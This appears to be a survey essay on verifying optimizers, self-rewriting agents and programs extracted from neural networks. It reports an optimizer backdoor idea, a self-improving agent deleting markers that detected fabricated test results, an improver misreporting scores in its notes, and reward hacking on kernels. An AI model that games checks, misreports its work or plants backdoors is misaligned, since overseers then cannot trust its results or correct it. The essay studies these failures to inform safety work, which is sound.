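Reading Lion's formula also reveals that one batch can keep moving a weight for thousands of steps. Suppose a weight matters only for one rare word, which appears in a single training batch. The batch leaves a small value in *m*. In later batches the weight's gradient is zero, so *m* shrinks by 1% per step but keeps its sign. Lion uses only the sign, so it keeps moving the weight by the full learning rate. After 5,000 steps with η = 0.0001, that batch has moved the weight by about 0.5, whereas plain gradient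 descent would have moved it once. This could happen to the numbers that represent a rare word at a language model's input, which get no gradient from batches without that word. An attacker who could insert only a few training examples might benefit from this.

A malicious author could replace λθ in the second line of Lion with λ(θ − θ*), where θ* is a stored set of target weights. This looks like ordinary weight decay, but it pulls the network towards whatever behaviour the author has built into θ*. A reader would probably notice the extra variable and the large file it came from. A six-line formula with a few constants is too short to hold detailed instructions, such as which web host to contact. Lion also draws no random numbers, so it can't be used to plant the kind of backdoor that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues hid in random numbers, though other parts of the training code still could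 be. These reassurances don't apply to a rule like DiscoRL, which is itself a set of learned weights.

Ablation, which means removing one part of the rule and retraining, shows how that part affects what the developer measures. When Chen and colleagues replaced Lion's two averaging constants with a single one, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 79.5% or 79.9%, depending on the constant. But removing a hidden pull towards θ* could leave accuracy unchanged, and the developer might then delete the term as useless without learning what it did. To discover its purpose, they would have to test for the unwanted behaviour itself.

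Repeated training can help establish whether the rule causes a behaviour that someone has already noticed. The developer could train five networks with the new rule and five with AdamW, using the same data and the same five starting points. If the behaviour appeared in all five networks trained with the new rule and in none trained with AdamW, chance would be an unlikely explanation. There are 252 ways to choose five networks from ten, so this result would occur by chance at most once in 252 times.

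A general difference between the two groups would be much less informative, because a better optimizer is supposed to produce different networks. One image classifier that Chen and colleagues trained with Lion had a higher training loss than its AdamW counterpart (0.75 against 0.61) but classified new pictures more accurately. Few developers can afford to train their largest model ten times, so they would have to compare smaller ones and would miss any effect that appears only at full size. Similarly, many programs in the search for Lion looked good until someone tried them on a larger network.

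## Agents that rewrite their own code

A new optimizer improves an AI system through further training. An agent can also improve itself without training, by rewriting its own harness. The rewritten agent then makes the next change, so one bad rewrite can affect every later version.

### Rewriting only after a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the program's own initial code, whatever is known about its surroundings, and a utility *u*, such as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher looks for a replacement program together with a proof that, at some time *t*,

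*u*(switch to the replacement) > *u*(keep the present program).

The right-hand side includes the value of continuing to search, since a machine that keeps its present program may find a better rewrite later. The proof therefore has to show that switching now is better than waiting. The left-hand side includes the rewards that later versions earn, so a single proof also covers all the further rewrites that the change leads to.

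Some of these proofs are easy. If a rewrite doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher and takes little time to install, one can show that it is worthwhile without calculating the utility of making it or of not making it. But the machine has to ignore any good rewrite whose benefit it cannot prove, and Schmidhuber notes that in some environments it could never prove that any rewrite is useful.

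For agents built on language models, such proofs are out of reach. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool that runs tests to a coding agent. The tool may help or confuse the agent, depending on the task and how the agent's model was trained. A proof would need axioms describing how billions of learned weights respond to the tool and what software problems people will bring to the agent. Even a valid proof would protect only what the utility function includes, so if the function left out something people cared about, the machine could prove that sacrificing it was worthwhile.

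### Scores instead of proofs

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a benchmark score. It keeps an archive of coding agents, which at first contains only one, and repeats these steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a child.
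4. The system tries the child on 10 coding tasks, and tries the more promising ones on up to 200.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The language model's weights never change, and the agents cannot edit the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. The first agent could only run shell commands and view or replace whole files. Its descendants could also edit single passages, make several attempts at a task, and have a model choose the best attempt. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

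A child can join the archive even if it scores lower than its parent. On SWE-bench, the final agent's ancestors include two that scored lower than their parents, so a rule that accepted only improvements would have ended the lineage that produced the final agent. The archive limits the damage from bad changes because the system can always go back to an earlier agent.

### The missing markers

Language models sometimes report that they have run unit tests when they haven't. In one experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine had to reduce such false reports, and some of its agents developed real countermeasures. The Decoder reports that in other cases the system removed the markers that the researchers used to detect made-up results. An agent could therefore get a good score without becoming more truthful.

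The researchers could trace this because the removal was an edit to readable code. The archive records each agent's code and parent, so one can compare the two versions to find the deleted lines, then list every descendant that inherited the deletion.

A reviewer still has to look at those lines and know that they matter, which is hard to rely on when reviewers miss about half of planted defects. It would be safer if a program that the agent cannot edit wrote the markers.

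### Running a draft before submitting it

*VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses two agents. The executor fixes software problems, and the improver reads the executor's failed attempts and rewrites the executor's harness. The paper calls the improver the "optimizer", but it does not train weights. The improver may also rewrite its own prompts, instruction files, notes, tools and hooks (code that runs automatically at fixed points). The improver's new code loads only if it passes a safety check and a test run; otherwise the old version stays in place.

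In a first experiment, Wang and colleagues varied whether the improver could rewrite itself and whether it could try out a draft on a training task before submitting it:

| Improver | Test tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None (the initial harness) | 33.95% |
| Fixed, cannot run drafts | 39.20% |
| Rewrites itself, cannot run drafts | 31.79% |
| Fixed, can run drafts | 39.81% |
| Rewrites itself, can run drafts | 41.05% |

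The 31.79% is a second measurement of the initial harness, because none of that improver's later versions did better on the validation tasks. The same harness scored 33.95% in the other measurement, a gap larger than the difference between the last two rows. Each row also comes from a single run. The experiment is good evidence that a self-rewriting improver needs to run its drafts, but weak evidence that self-rewriting helps.

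The logs help explain the first finding. The improver that couldn't run drafts wrote a hook to rescue attempts that had stopped early, but the hook produced output in a form the system rejected, causing errors in 13 of 50 validation runs. The improver noticed only in the next round. It eventually discarded its edits and wrote in its own prompt that scores differed "for reasons I cannot see".

Wang and colleagues prove that rereading the same logs can't solve this problem. Suppose a failure has two possible causes, with probabilities λ and 1 − λ, and each needs a different repair. Let β measure how well the evidence fits both causes, from 0 if it settles the question to 1 if it fits them equally. Any improver that only rereads the evidence will choose the wrong repair with probability at least

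λ(1 − λ)β².

If the causes are equally likely and β is 0.8, that is 16%. Running a draft produces new evidence. If each run has an overlap of 0.5, the best possible decision after three runs is wrong at most 5% of the time (½ × 0.8 × 0.5³).

The full system can also replay a recorded failure and change a single step to see whether that step caused the failure. Its best harness solved 42.3% of the Python test tasks and 37.7% of a newer set in five languages, compared with 39.2% and 29.3% for the best existing methods.

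In only 17 of 170 draft evaluations had the draft fixed a failing task it was aimed at. Across 18 runs, the submitted edits fixed 148 validation tasks and broke 134, counting only changes that recurred on a rerun. A developer who looked only at the total score would miss nearly all of that breakage. The checks inform the improver's decision, but it may still submit a draft that failed them.

### What the improver built for itself

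Wang and colleagues audited everything the improver had built for itself in five runs with different executors. Of the 51 items, 28 were prompts, instructions or notes in English, and 23 were tools or hooks in code. Some are safeguards that a human engineer might have added. One hook flags benchmark task names in a submitted file, which could mean the edit is tailored to those tasks. In a later run with the full system, the improver wrote a hook that blocks a submission once if the draft has not been run.

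Other items were faulty. In one round, a tool crashed every time the improver called it, and another tool misread the records it was meant to analyze. In the run that produced the best harness, the improver wrote in its notes that a harness had a training score of 31 out of 110, when the logs show 37, and it mentioned a working session that never took place. Later rounds start from these notes, so an error can persist. To find out what happened, a reviewer should read logs that the agent cannot edit.

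### Rewriting a research agent

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, applied the idea to agents that do AI research, such as training a model to reach a higher score. Their system, AIDE², proposes a rewrite of the current research agent and runs the new version on a set of tasks with a fixed budget. The agent sees one set of scores while it works, and AIDE² uses a second, hidden set to decide whether to keep the rewrite.

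In eight days AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, raising the hidden grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The seven acceptances are limited evidence of improvement, because if no rewrite made any difference and the grades varied only by chance, a series of 100 would still set about four new records after the first. It is better evidence that the final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks that played no part in the search.

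Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking on GPU kernels. Each agent optimized kernels for speed in isolation, and the researchers then measured how much of the speedup remained in real training programs. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% for the last, compared with 39% for the engineers' agent. With only 38 test cases, the difference between 32% and 39% is about three cases. Nobody knows which rewrites caused the fall, so it is unclear whether further rewrites would preserve it.

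The final agent's code contains a safeguard that has no effect. It is meant to keep the agent from choosing a solution that got one high score by luck, and it does this by penalising each solution according to its distance from the median of the top scores. But the penalty never changes the order of the solutions, so the agent always picks the one it would have picked without it. A reviewer who read the code comment but didn't check the arithmetic would wrongly conclude that the safeguard works.

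In another change, the agent repaired one task's hidden scoring script, which had crashed on every test case if a single case failed. The repair was useful, but the same access would let an agent corrupt the program that grades it.

Srikanth and colleagues describe the evolved agents as complex and difficult to interpret, and they can't tell which parts improve performance and which are leftovers. A person can read each of the seven accepted changes and still not understand the resulting agent.

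### Changing the judge as well

The systems described so far keep the scoring method fixed. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the judges that assign the scores evolve too. This is useful for work such as writing scientific papers, where no program can compute a score and an AI reviewer has to supply one.

The search runs in stages. During each stage, the same frozen judge grades all the agents while the search develops possible replacements for it. At the end of the stage, a replacement takes over only if it does better than the current judge on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected. When that happens, the system erases every score that depended on the old judge, because scores from two judges aren't comparable.

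The clearest gain was in programming, where ordinary tests could confirm it. On the DeepSWE benchmark, an agent that evolved alongside a code reviewer solved 82.1% of held-out tasks. An agent produced by the same kind of search with fixed scoring solved 75.0%, and the underlying model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 68.8% at the same level of effort.

Results that depend on AI judges are harder to interpret. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers by the best evolved writer, compared with 21.8% for the baseline, but individual reviewers accepted from 5% to 86% of that writer's papers. On mathematical proofs, the best evolved agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7, and a human-designed system averaged 4.07. Without the grader that had evolved in the same search, the evolved agent scored 4.03 and the human-designed system scored 4.08.

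Evolving the judges can also correct a known bias. One AI reviewer accepted machine-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues took machine-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted and added them to the examples a new reviewer should reject. The search then found a reviewer that accepted machine-written and human-written papers at similar rates. Their method assumes that all the added papers deserved rejection, whatever their quality.

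### What one can prove about a harness

A harness is ordinary code, but it repeatedly calls a model whose weights nobody has verified. A proof can deal with this by treating the model as an unknown function, much as STOKE treats multiplication. Let *m*₁, *m*₂, … be the texts that the model returns, and let *A* be the set of permitted actions. The statement to prove is:

*for every sequence m₁, m₂, …, each action that the harness carries out is in A.*

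Suppose a harness has two tools, one that reads files and one that writes them, and both reject any path outside the project folder. To prove that the agent can't read or write files outside that folder, one only has to verify those two tools and show that the harness has no other way to act. The proof then holds for any model, including a malicious one. The same approach can prove that the harness stops after a fixed number of calls, provided each call returns, or that it never starts a new call once it has used up its budget.

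The agent's tools determine how much such a proof can guarantee. The first agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine could run any shell command, including commands that read any accessible file or start another program. Its harness therefore guarantees very little, and a sandbox, an isolated environment around the agent, has to limit what the agent can do. Zhang and colleagues warn users of their published code that model-written programs may behave destructively even without malicious intent.

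If a sandbox blocks network access for every program inside it, it also blocks access for every future version of the agent, so nobody has to repeat the proof after a rewrite. The operating system and the sandbox software then become part of the trusted base.

Developers can also restrict the form of the agent's code. Gumbau Mezquita points out that Rice's theorem doesn't apply to structural properties, such as the length of a program's description. A checker could reject any new version that calls functions outside an approved list. It would reject some harmless programs, and in Python it would also have to forbid code that builds and runs new code from text.

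None of this shows that the agent's plans are sound. Replacing the Darwin Gödel Machine's first harness with its best one raised the score from 23.0% to 33.0% with OpenAI's o3-mini, and from 19.0% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The code was identical in both cases, so the difference in gains came from the models, which the proof does not cover. The effect of the 28 English items in the VERSE audit also depends on how a model responds to them. Permitted actions can also do harm, since an agent confined to the project folder can still delete good work there.

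### Approving changes one at a time

If an agent's first version has a property, and the developer accepts each new version only with a sound proof that it has the property too, then every accepted version has the property, however many there are.

The proof has to cover the whole new program, because changes that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. One rewrite might let an agent read a folder that contains passwords, and a later one might let it send web requests. Someone who looks only at the edited lines could reasonably approve both, and the agent could then send the passwords to a stranger. A proof about the whole program that no password leaves the machine would fail at the second change.

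When tests are used to check an agent's changes, the risk of accepting a bad one grows with the number of bad changes proposed. If each check has a 1% chance of passing a bad change, and an agent proposes 100 bad changes, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%. Reducing this to 5% requires lowering the chance for each change to about 0.05%, which takes roughly 1.7 times as many passing tests per change. The tests also have to be fresh and independent. Gumbau Mezquita proves that for any limited checks of this kind, some series of versions passes at every stage while violating the property throughout.

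Reusing the same tests weakens the evidence further, because the agent can adapt to them. Wang and colleagues derive a bound on the error in validation scores. For 50 tasks and seven harnesses, it guarantees with 95% confidence only that each score is within about 24 percentage points of its true value. The bound is looser if the improver learns anything from the scores.

Small losses can accumulate as well. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, let *Q* be a judge's true score on the fixed examples, and suppose every estimate of *Q* is within η of the truth. The judge with the highest estimate takes over, so

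*Q*(new) ≥ *Q*(old) − 2η.

If η is 2 percentage points, one replacement can lose up to 4 points, and ten replacements can lose up to 40. The developer can keep these losses from adding up by storing each judge's estimate and never measuring it again. The stored estimates then never fall from one judge to the next, so the last judge's true score is at most 2η below the first one's, however many replacements there are. This limits the loss only on those examples, and a judge could still become worse at everything the examples leave out.

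All these bounds assume that the agent can't change the rules for accepting a new version. The four recent systems each keep at least part of those rules outside the agent's reach, although the missing markers and the patched scoring script show that gaps can easily remain. Schmidhuber's machine, by contrast, may replace even its own proof searcher. Gödel showed that a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent can't use its axioms to show that a new proof checker based on the same axioms will never accept a false statement. It could still prove that the new checker accepts only proofs the old one would have accepted, which would make the new checker sound if the old one was.

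## Replacing learned weights with programs

A proof about a harness does not verify the decisions of the language model inside it. A more radical option is to replace the network in the finished system with a program.

### Learning with a network, running a program

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose using neural networks to discover how to do a task, but not to do it. An AI would turn what the network learned into ordinary code and prove that the code meets a specification, and people would deploy only the code. People would control the specification, and no AI would write the proof checker.

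Tegmark and Omohundro argue that networks owe their success to how well they learn. Training can improve weights gradually because gradients show which way to change each one, whereas a search through all possible programs has no such guide. After training, a network is one way of organising a computation, so they expect no loss of performance from verified software that does the same job. A program that runs the network's weights would perform just as well but would be no easier to verify, so the proposal requires a program that performs as well as the network and is simple enough to verify.

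They suggest two ways to get such a program. A language model could write it directly, much as a physicist writes down a law of motion, or a second AI could study the trained network's weights and translate what it finds into code. They concede that an AI might need human-level general intelligence before it could write down everything it knows. In that case, the method might arrive too late.

Tegmark has since conjectured that more intelligent networks will be able to export a larger share of their knowledge as code. He points out that cats can't code at all, while people can write down a modest part of what they know. He also reports that AI systems writing both code and proof from a formal specification succeeded 27% of the time in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, a language designed for verified programming. He expected these rates to rise quickly, but they apply only when a specification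 already exists. Nobody has a formal specification for translation, image generation or chat, which are Tegmark and Omohundro's own examples of tasks where networks beat anything people can code.

### Reading a program off a small network

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), including Tegmark, presented MIPS, a system that translates very small networks into Python automatically. It works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a few numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. If *x*ᵢ is the current item, *h*ᵢ the hidden state and *y*ᵢ the output, then

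*h*ᵢ = *f*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *x*ᵢ) and *y*ᵢ = *g*(*h*ᵢ).

One of the tasks was to add two binary numbers, given one digit of each at a time. MIPS goes through five steps:

1. It trains networks of different sizes and looks for the smallest one that makes no mistakes on the test data.
2. It rewrites the weights in a simpler form that computes the same function, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
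3. It turns the hidden states into whole numbers. For addition, 10,000 recorded states form four tight clusters, which MIPS labels with two bits. In other tasks the states lie on a regular grid. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 equal 1.5 × 1, 2, 4 and 5, plus 0.2, so MIPS stores them as 1, 2, 4 and 5.
4. It reads off a finite-state machine, which is a table that gives the next state and the output for every combination of state and input.
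5. It searches for the simplest formulas that reproduce the table, and inserts them into a Python program.

For addition, the two bits turn out to be the output digit and the carry. If the carry is *k* and the next two digits are *c* and *d*, the program computes

- new output digit = *k* XOR *c* XOR *d*, which is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1
- new carry = 1 if *k* + *c* + *d* > 1, and 0 otherwise.

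MIPS recovered the binary version of the addition method children learn at school from the network's weights alone. Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny to prove that the method correctly adds any two binary numbers. The proof works because the two input digits and the incoming carry, *k* + *c* + *d*, always sum to the output digit plus twice the new carry, so each step preserves the total. They had to write the proof by hand.

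MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 and failed on 13 that MIPS solved. The comparison was uneven because GPT-4 Turbo had one example of each task and three attempts, while the networks trained on large amounts of data. It is also out of date. The 13 tasks include adding the last two numbers in a list, which a current model could easily program from a description.

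Comparing MIPS with the networks themselves is more informative about the proposal. The networks solved all 62 tasks, because Michaud and colleagues had left out every task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly. MIPS failed to turn 30 of these networks into perfect programs. Sometimes the hidden states were too noisy to round correctly. In other cases, such as finding the most common number in a list, the network stored information in continuous quantities that MIPS couldn't represent.

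### Programs inside transformers

Researchers have since extended the idea to transformers, the type of network used in language models. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) redesigned the transformer to make programs easier to extract. Each part of the network either copies a number from elsewhere in the list or combines two numbers, and training gradually fixes which numbers it uses. The extracted programs were perfect on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, compared with 21 for MIPS. They also handled five tasks with continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object, which MIPS can't attempt. On binary addition, the new program was right 99% of the time, while MIPS's was exact. The redesigned network is also less powerful than a standard transformer, since it may need more layers for longer inputs if a task combines information from many places.

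Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, studied small, ordinary transformers. They proved that such a network can always be translated exactly into a program if layer normalisation, one of its operations, is linear. For a network that finds the most frequent character in a text, the program had 16,201,616 lines. They then removed everything that made little difference to the output, leaving three lines that count the characters and favour the most frequent.

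This kind of reduction worked only for networks that could handle longer inputs than those in their training data. It succeeded for all eight algorithmic tasks where a network could do this, and for 9 of 14 formal languages (sets of strings that follow exact rules). It failed for the remaining six tasks and languages. A network may therefore be more likely to contain a short program if it has learned a general method than if it relies on many special cases.

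Huang and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if the program gave the same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs. *BlockCert* (2025) objects more broadly that extracted mechanisms usually come without a guarantee that they reproduce the original network. A mismatch matters less to a developer who deploys the program instead of the network, because the developer can check the program against the task's specification, if there is one. But Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, because its training data is so varied. At best, they expect it to contain short programs for particular tasks.

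### Decision trees that copy a network

Game-playing and robot control fall between toy problems and language in complexity. A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each situation, and a decision tree is a policy made of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the ball is to the left of the paddle. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a method that trains a tree to copy a network's policy.

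A tree trained only on recorded games makes small mistakes that lead to situations the network never reached. VIPER therefore lets the tree play, records what the network would have done in each situation, and trains a new tree on all the data so far. It repeats this many times, giving more weight to situations where a wrong action would do more harm. For the video game Pong, a tree that played perfectly needed 769 nodes with this weighting and 7,967 without it.

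| Task | Nodes in the tree | What Bastani and colleagues proved about the tree | Score, tree against network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Pong against a wall | 31 | It never loses, after one repair | 250 against 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | At five positions, small input errors don't change its action | 21 against 21 |
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | The pole stays up for the first ten steps, under simplified physics | 200 against 200 |
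| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | Nothing | 4,014 against 4,189 |

The simplified Pong game has exact rules, so "never loses" can be defined exactly. Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that whenever the ball is in the upper half of the screen, it will be back there within 40 steps. The tree had played perfectly in tests, but an SMT solver found that it can lose when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, because the paddle can move back and forth and miss the ball. They added one test to the tree, and the solver then proved in under five seconds that no losing case remained. The original network didn't make this mistake, so copying had introduced it, but they had no way of knowing whether the network would lose from some other position.

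The proof for the pole is much weaker, since it covers only ten steps and a test run lasts 200. Bastani and colleagues also wanted to prove that the cart and pole would settle at the target. Neither the network nor the tree that copied it had this property, so they trained another tree to copy a standard mathematical controller. They proved that this tree had the property near the target, but it contains nothing a network had learned.

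In 2018, verification was much faster for trees than for networks. It took less than three seconds to compute how large an input error the Pong tree could tolerate at one position. The tool Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds to do the same for a network at each of four positions, and it had not finished a fifth after an hour. Tools for small networks have since become much faster. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) uses a language model to write the weights of a small policy and a model checker, which explores the states a system can reach, to verify the policy. A developer may therefore not need to replace the weights of a small policy to get a proof.

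A decision tree isn't necessarily readable. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can't follow the computation in VIPER's deep trees, even though a computer can verify them.

### Policies that language models write

Language models can now write policies without a network to copy. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model, write Python programs that play text-based games. After each attempt, the model received the program's illegal moves and its score, then revised the code.

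On 16 one-player games, the programs averaged 0.870 out of 1. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, choosing each move itself with a high reasoning setting, averaged 0.844. The lead is narrow, and GPT-5.2 did better on five games, the program on three, and they tied on eight. Newer models might both play better and write better programs. The programs cost almost nothing to run, whereas the tests of GPT-5.2 cost about $640. Lou and colleagues didn't try this on two-player games, because a good policy for those usually has to search the opponent's possible replies.

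*Code Evolution for Control* (2026) also reports programs that compete with trained networks on control tasks. But the programming language can limit how well a program performs. *DiPRL* (2026) acknowledges that its language has no loops, so if the best strategy needs one, the method may produce a readable program that performs worse.

These comparisons measure performance but do not prove safety. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) tried to measure performance and prove safety for steel rolling, in which a hot slab passes repeatedly between rollers until it is thin enough. Before each pass, a controller chooses how far to squeeze the slab, how long to wait and how fast to roll. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the controllers, and a simulator scored them. The best controller averaged 60.9 on 81 test jobs, compared with 46.7 for a simple handwritten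 one. An automatic audit proved key safety properties of all 174 controllers it examined.

Even so, the best controller stalls under some unusual operating conditions. The proofs didn't reveal this because they don't cover whether the controller finishes the job. The controller also exceeded the limits on force or torque 13 times in the 81 jobs, against four times for the handwritten controller. The proofs cover the controller's actions but not the resulting forces, and the score penalised exceeding the limits without ruling it out. Siboni and colleagues conclude that the specification must also require progress. They didn't compare their controllers with a trained network, so their results don't show how much performance a factory would give up by using a program.

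Language models can also write the specification, which creates another risk. In *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies* (2025), a model turns an instruction for a robot into a list of constraints and then writes code to satisfy them. An SMT solver checks the code against the constraints. If the model misunderstands the instruction, the code and the constraints can contain the same mistake, and the code will pass the check.

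### Whether programs can compete

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing Python programs, supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't think this can replace work on the safety of neural networks. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that explicit software won't outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best, so people will keep using networks for those tasks and someone will have to manage the risks. He also doubts that narrow tools will stay narrow, because someone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would be best and carrying out the answer.

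Critics of Skalse's proposal to have networks write trustworthy programs add that hard tasks are full of exceptions. For judging whether a text is positive or negative, one critic expects a large set of special rules to be no more robust than a fairly small network trained on a stronger model's answers. A rule that counts "good" as praise needs an exception for "not good", and another for "not only good but cheap". Another critic suspects that intelligence may be too detailed and messy for anyone to understand except in outline.

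Skalse replies that the main problem with the old rule-based systems was how much work they took to build. IBM's Watson, which answered quiz questions, took a team of experts four years to build. A large group of language models could put centuries of work into such a system over a weekend. He accepts some loss of performance in exchange for transparency, and he doesn't mind rules that work only on average, provided people can understand them.

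The evidence supports him on the amount of work required. Gemini 2.5 Flash needed about 89 rounds of revision per game, and the 52 searches for steel controllers took about 27 hours in total. But in both cases a game or a simulator could score each draft immediately. For judging the tone of a text, more labour produces more rules, but there is no exact way to check them. A thousand rules also form 499,500 pairs that might interact, so a person could understand every rule and still not know what the whole program would do. Transparency makes faults easier to repair once someone has found them, as the extra test in the Pong tree illustrates.

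Skalse also argues that if no readable program for a task exists, nobody can completely understand a network that does the task, because anyone who did could write that understanding down as a program. A supporter adds that writing a program should be no harder than interpreting the network, because the programmer may also choose an entirely different method from the network's.

This argument is sound, but it concerns complete understanding, and developers can benefit from understanding much less. Bulut's summaries of weight changes exposed many backdoors without explaining how the network writes code. The network also keeps all its abilities if people understand only a tenth of it, but a program with a tenth of those abilities can't replace it. The argument also doesn't show that readable programs exist for most tasks, or that models could find them. Skalse leaves both questions open, and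 expects that in practice some parts of a competitive system would have to remain unreadable.

For now, programs look competitive with neural networks where the rules are exact or a simulator can score each attempt. Little evidence suggests that they can replace networks for open-ended language work, which is much of what people use AI for.

### Combining programs with networks

A system can also keep a network for only part of the job. Strong chess programs use ordinary code to search through possible moves and replies, and a network to score the positions at the end of the search.

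Suppose the program looks one move and one reply ahead. Move A leads to a position worth 0.3 or 0.6 to the program, depending on the reply, and move B leads to one worth 0.2 or 0.9. The opponent will choose the reply that is worse for the program, so A is worth 0.3 and B only 0.2. If the network overrates the 0.2 position by 0.15, B appears to be worth 0.35, and the program plays it even though it is 0.1 worse than A.

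One can prove that such losses are limited. Taking the highest or lowest of several scores never increases the largest error among them, so if every score is within ε of the right value, the chosen move is at most 2ε worse than the best one, however far ahead the program searches. One can also prove that the search code considers every legal move and finishes in time. Any forced checkmate it finds follows from the rules and doesn't depend on the network. But nobody can prove a small ε for every chess position, and the search tends to pick moves that the network overrates.

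One participant in the debate suggests shrinking the network further by having language models write a thousand small functions that detect features of a chess position, such as whether three pawns protect the king. Each function would have an exact meaning that a developer could verify. The network would then only weigh the features, leaving less of it to interpret, although nobody knows how much less.

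Lou and colleagues tested another way to divide the work, in which the model chooses a move and code written by the same model rejects it if it is illegal. In one chess competition, illegal moves had caused 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses. With the code added, it won 56.3% of its two-player games against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38.2%. The code let no illegal moves through in test runs of up to 10,000 steps for each of 145 games. If the moves were independent, this would imply a rate of illegal moves below about 0.03% for each game. For a game like chess, a proof could rule them out. The proof should also show that the code never blocks a legal move, since the tests counted only illegal moves that got through.

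A verified program can also override a network's unsafe actions. In the simplified Pong game, a developer could simulate each of the network's moves before carrying it out. If the repaired tree could still return the ball to the upper half of the screen after the move, the move would go ahead; otherwise the tree would choose instead. The combination could never lose, no matter how badly the network played. This requires an exact simulation of what happens next, which is available for a simple game but not for traffic or medicine.

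Networks are hardest to remove where a system has to interpret images. The Pong tree's input is seven numbers that describe the ball and the paddle, not the screen image, and many newer readable policies rely on a network to locate objects in the picture. If that network reports the wrong position, a correct tree can still miss the ball. The proofs about input errors help a little. At the five positions that Bastani and colleagues checked, the tree's action stays the same as long as no input is off by more than an amount between 0.5 and 2.8, depending on the position. To use this, a developer would need to know how large the vision network's errors can be, which for real images can usually only be estimated from tests.
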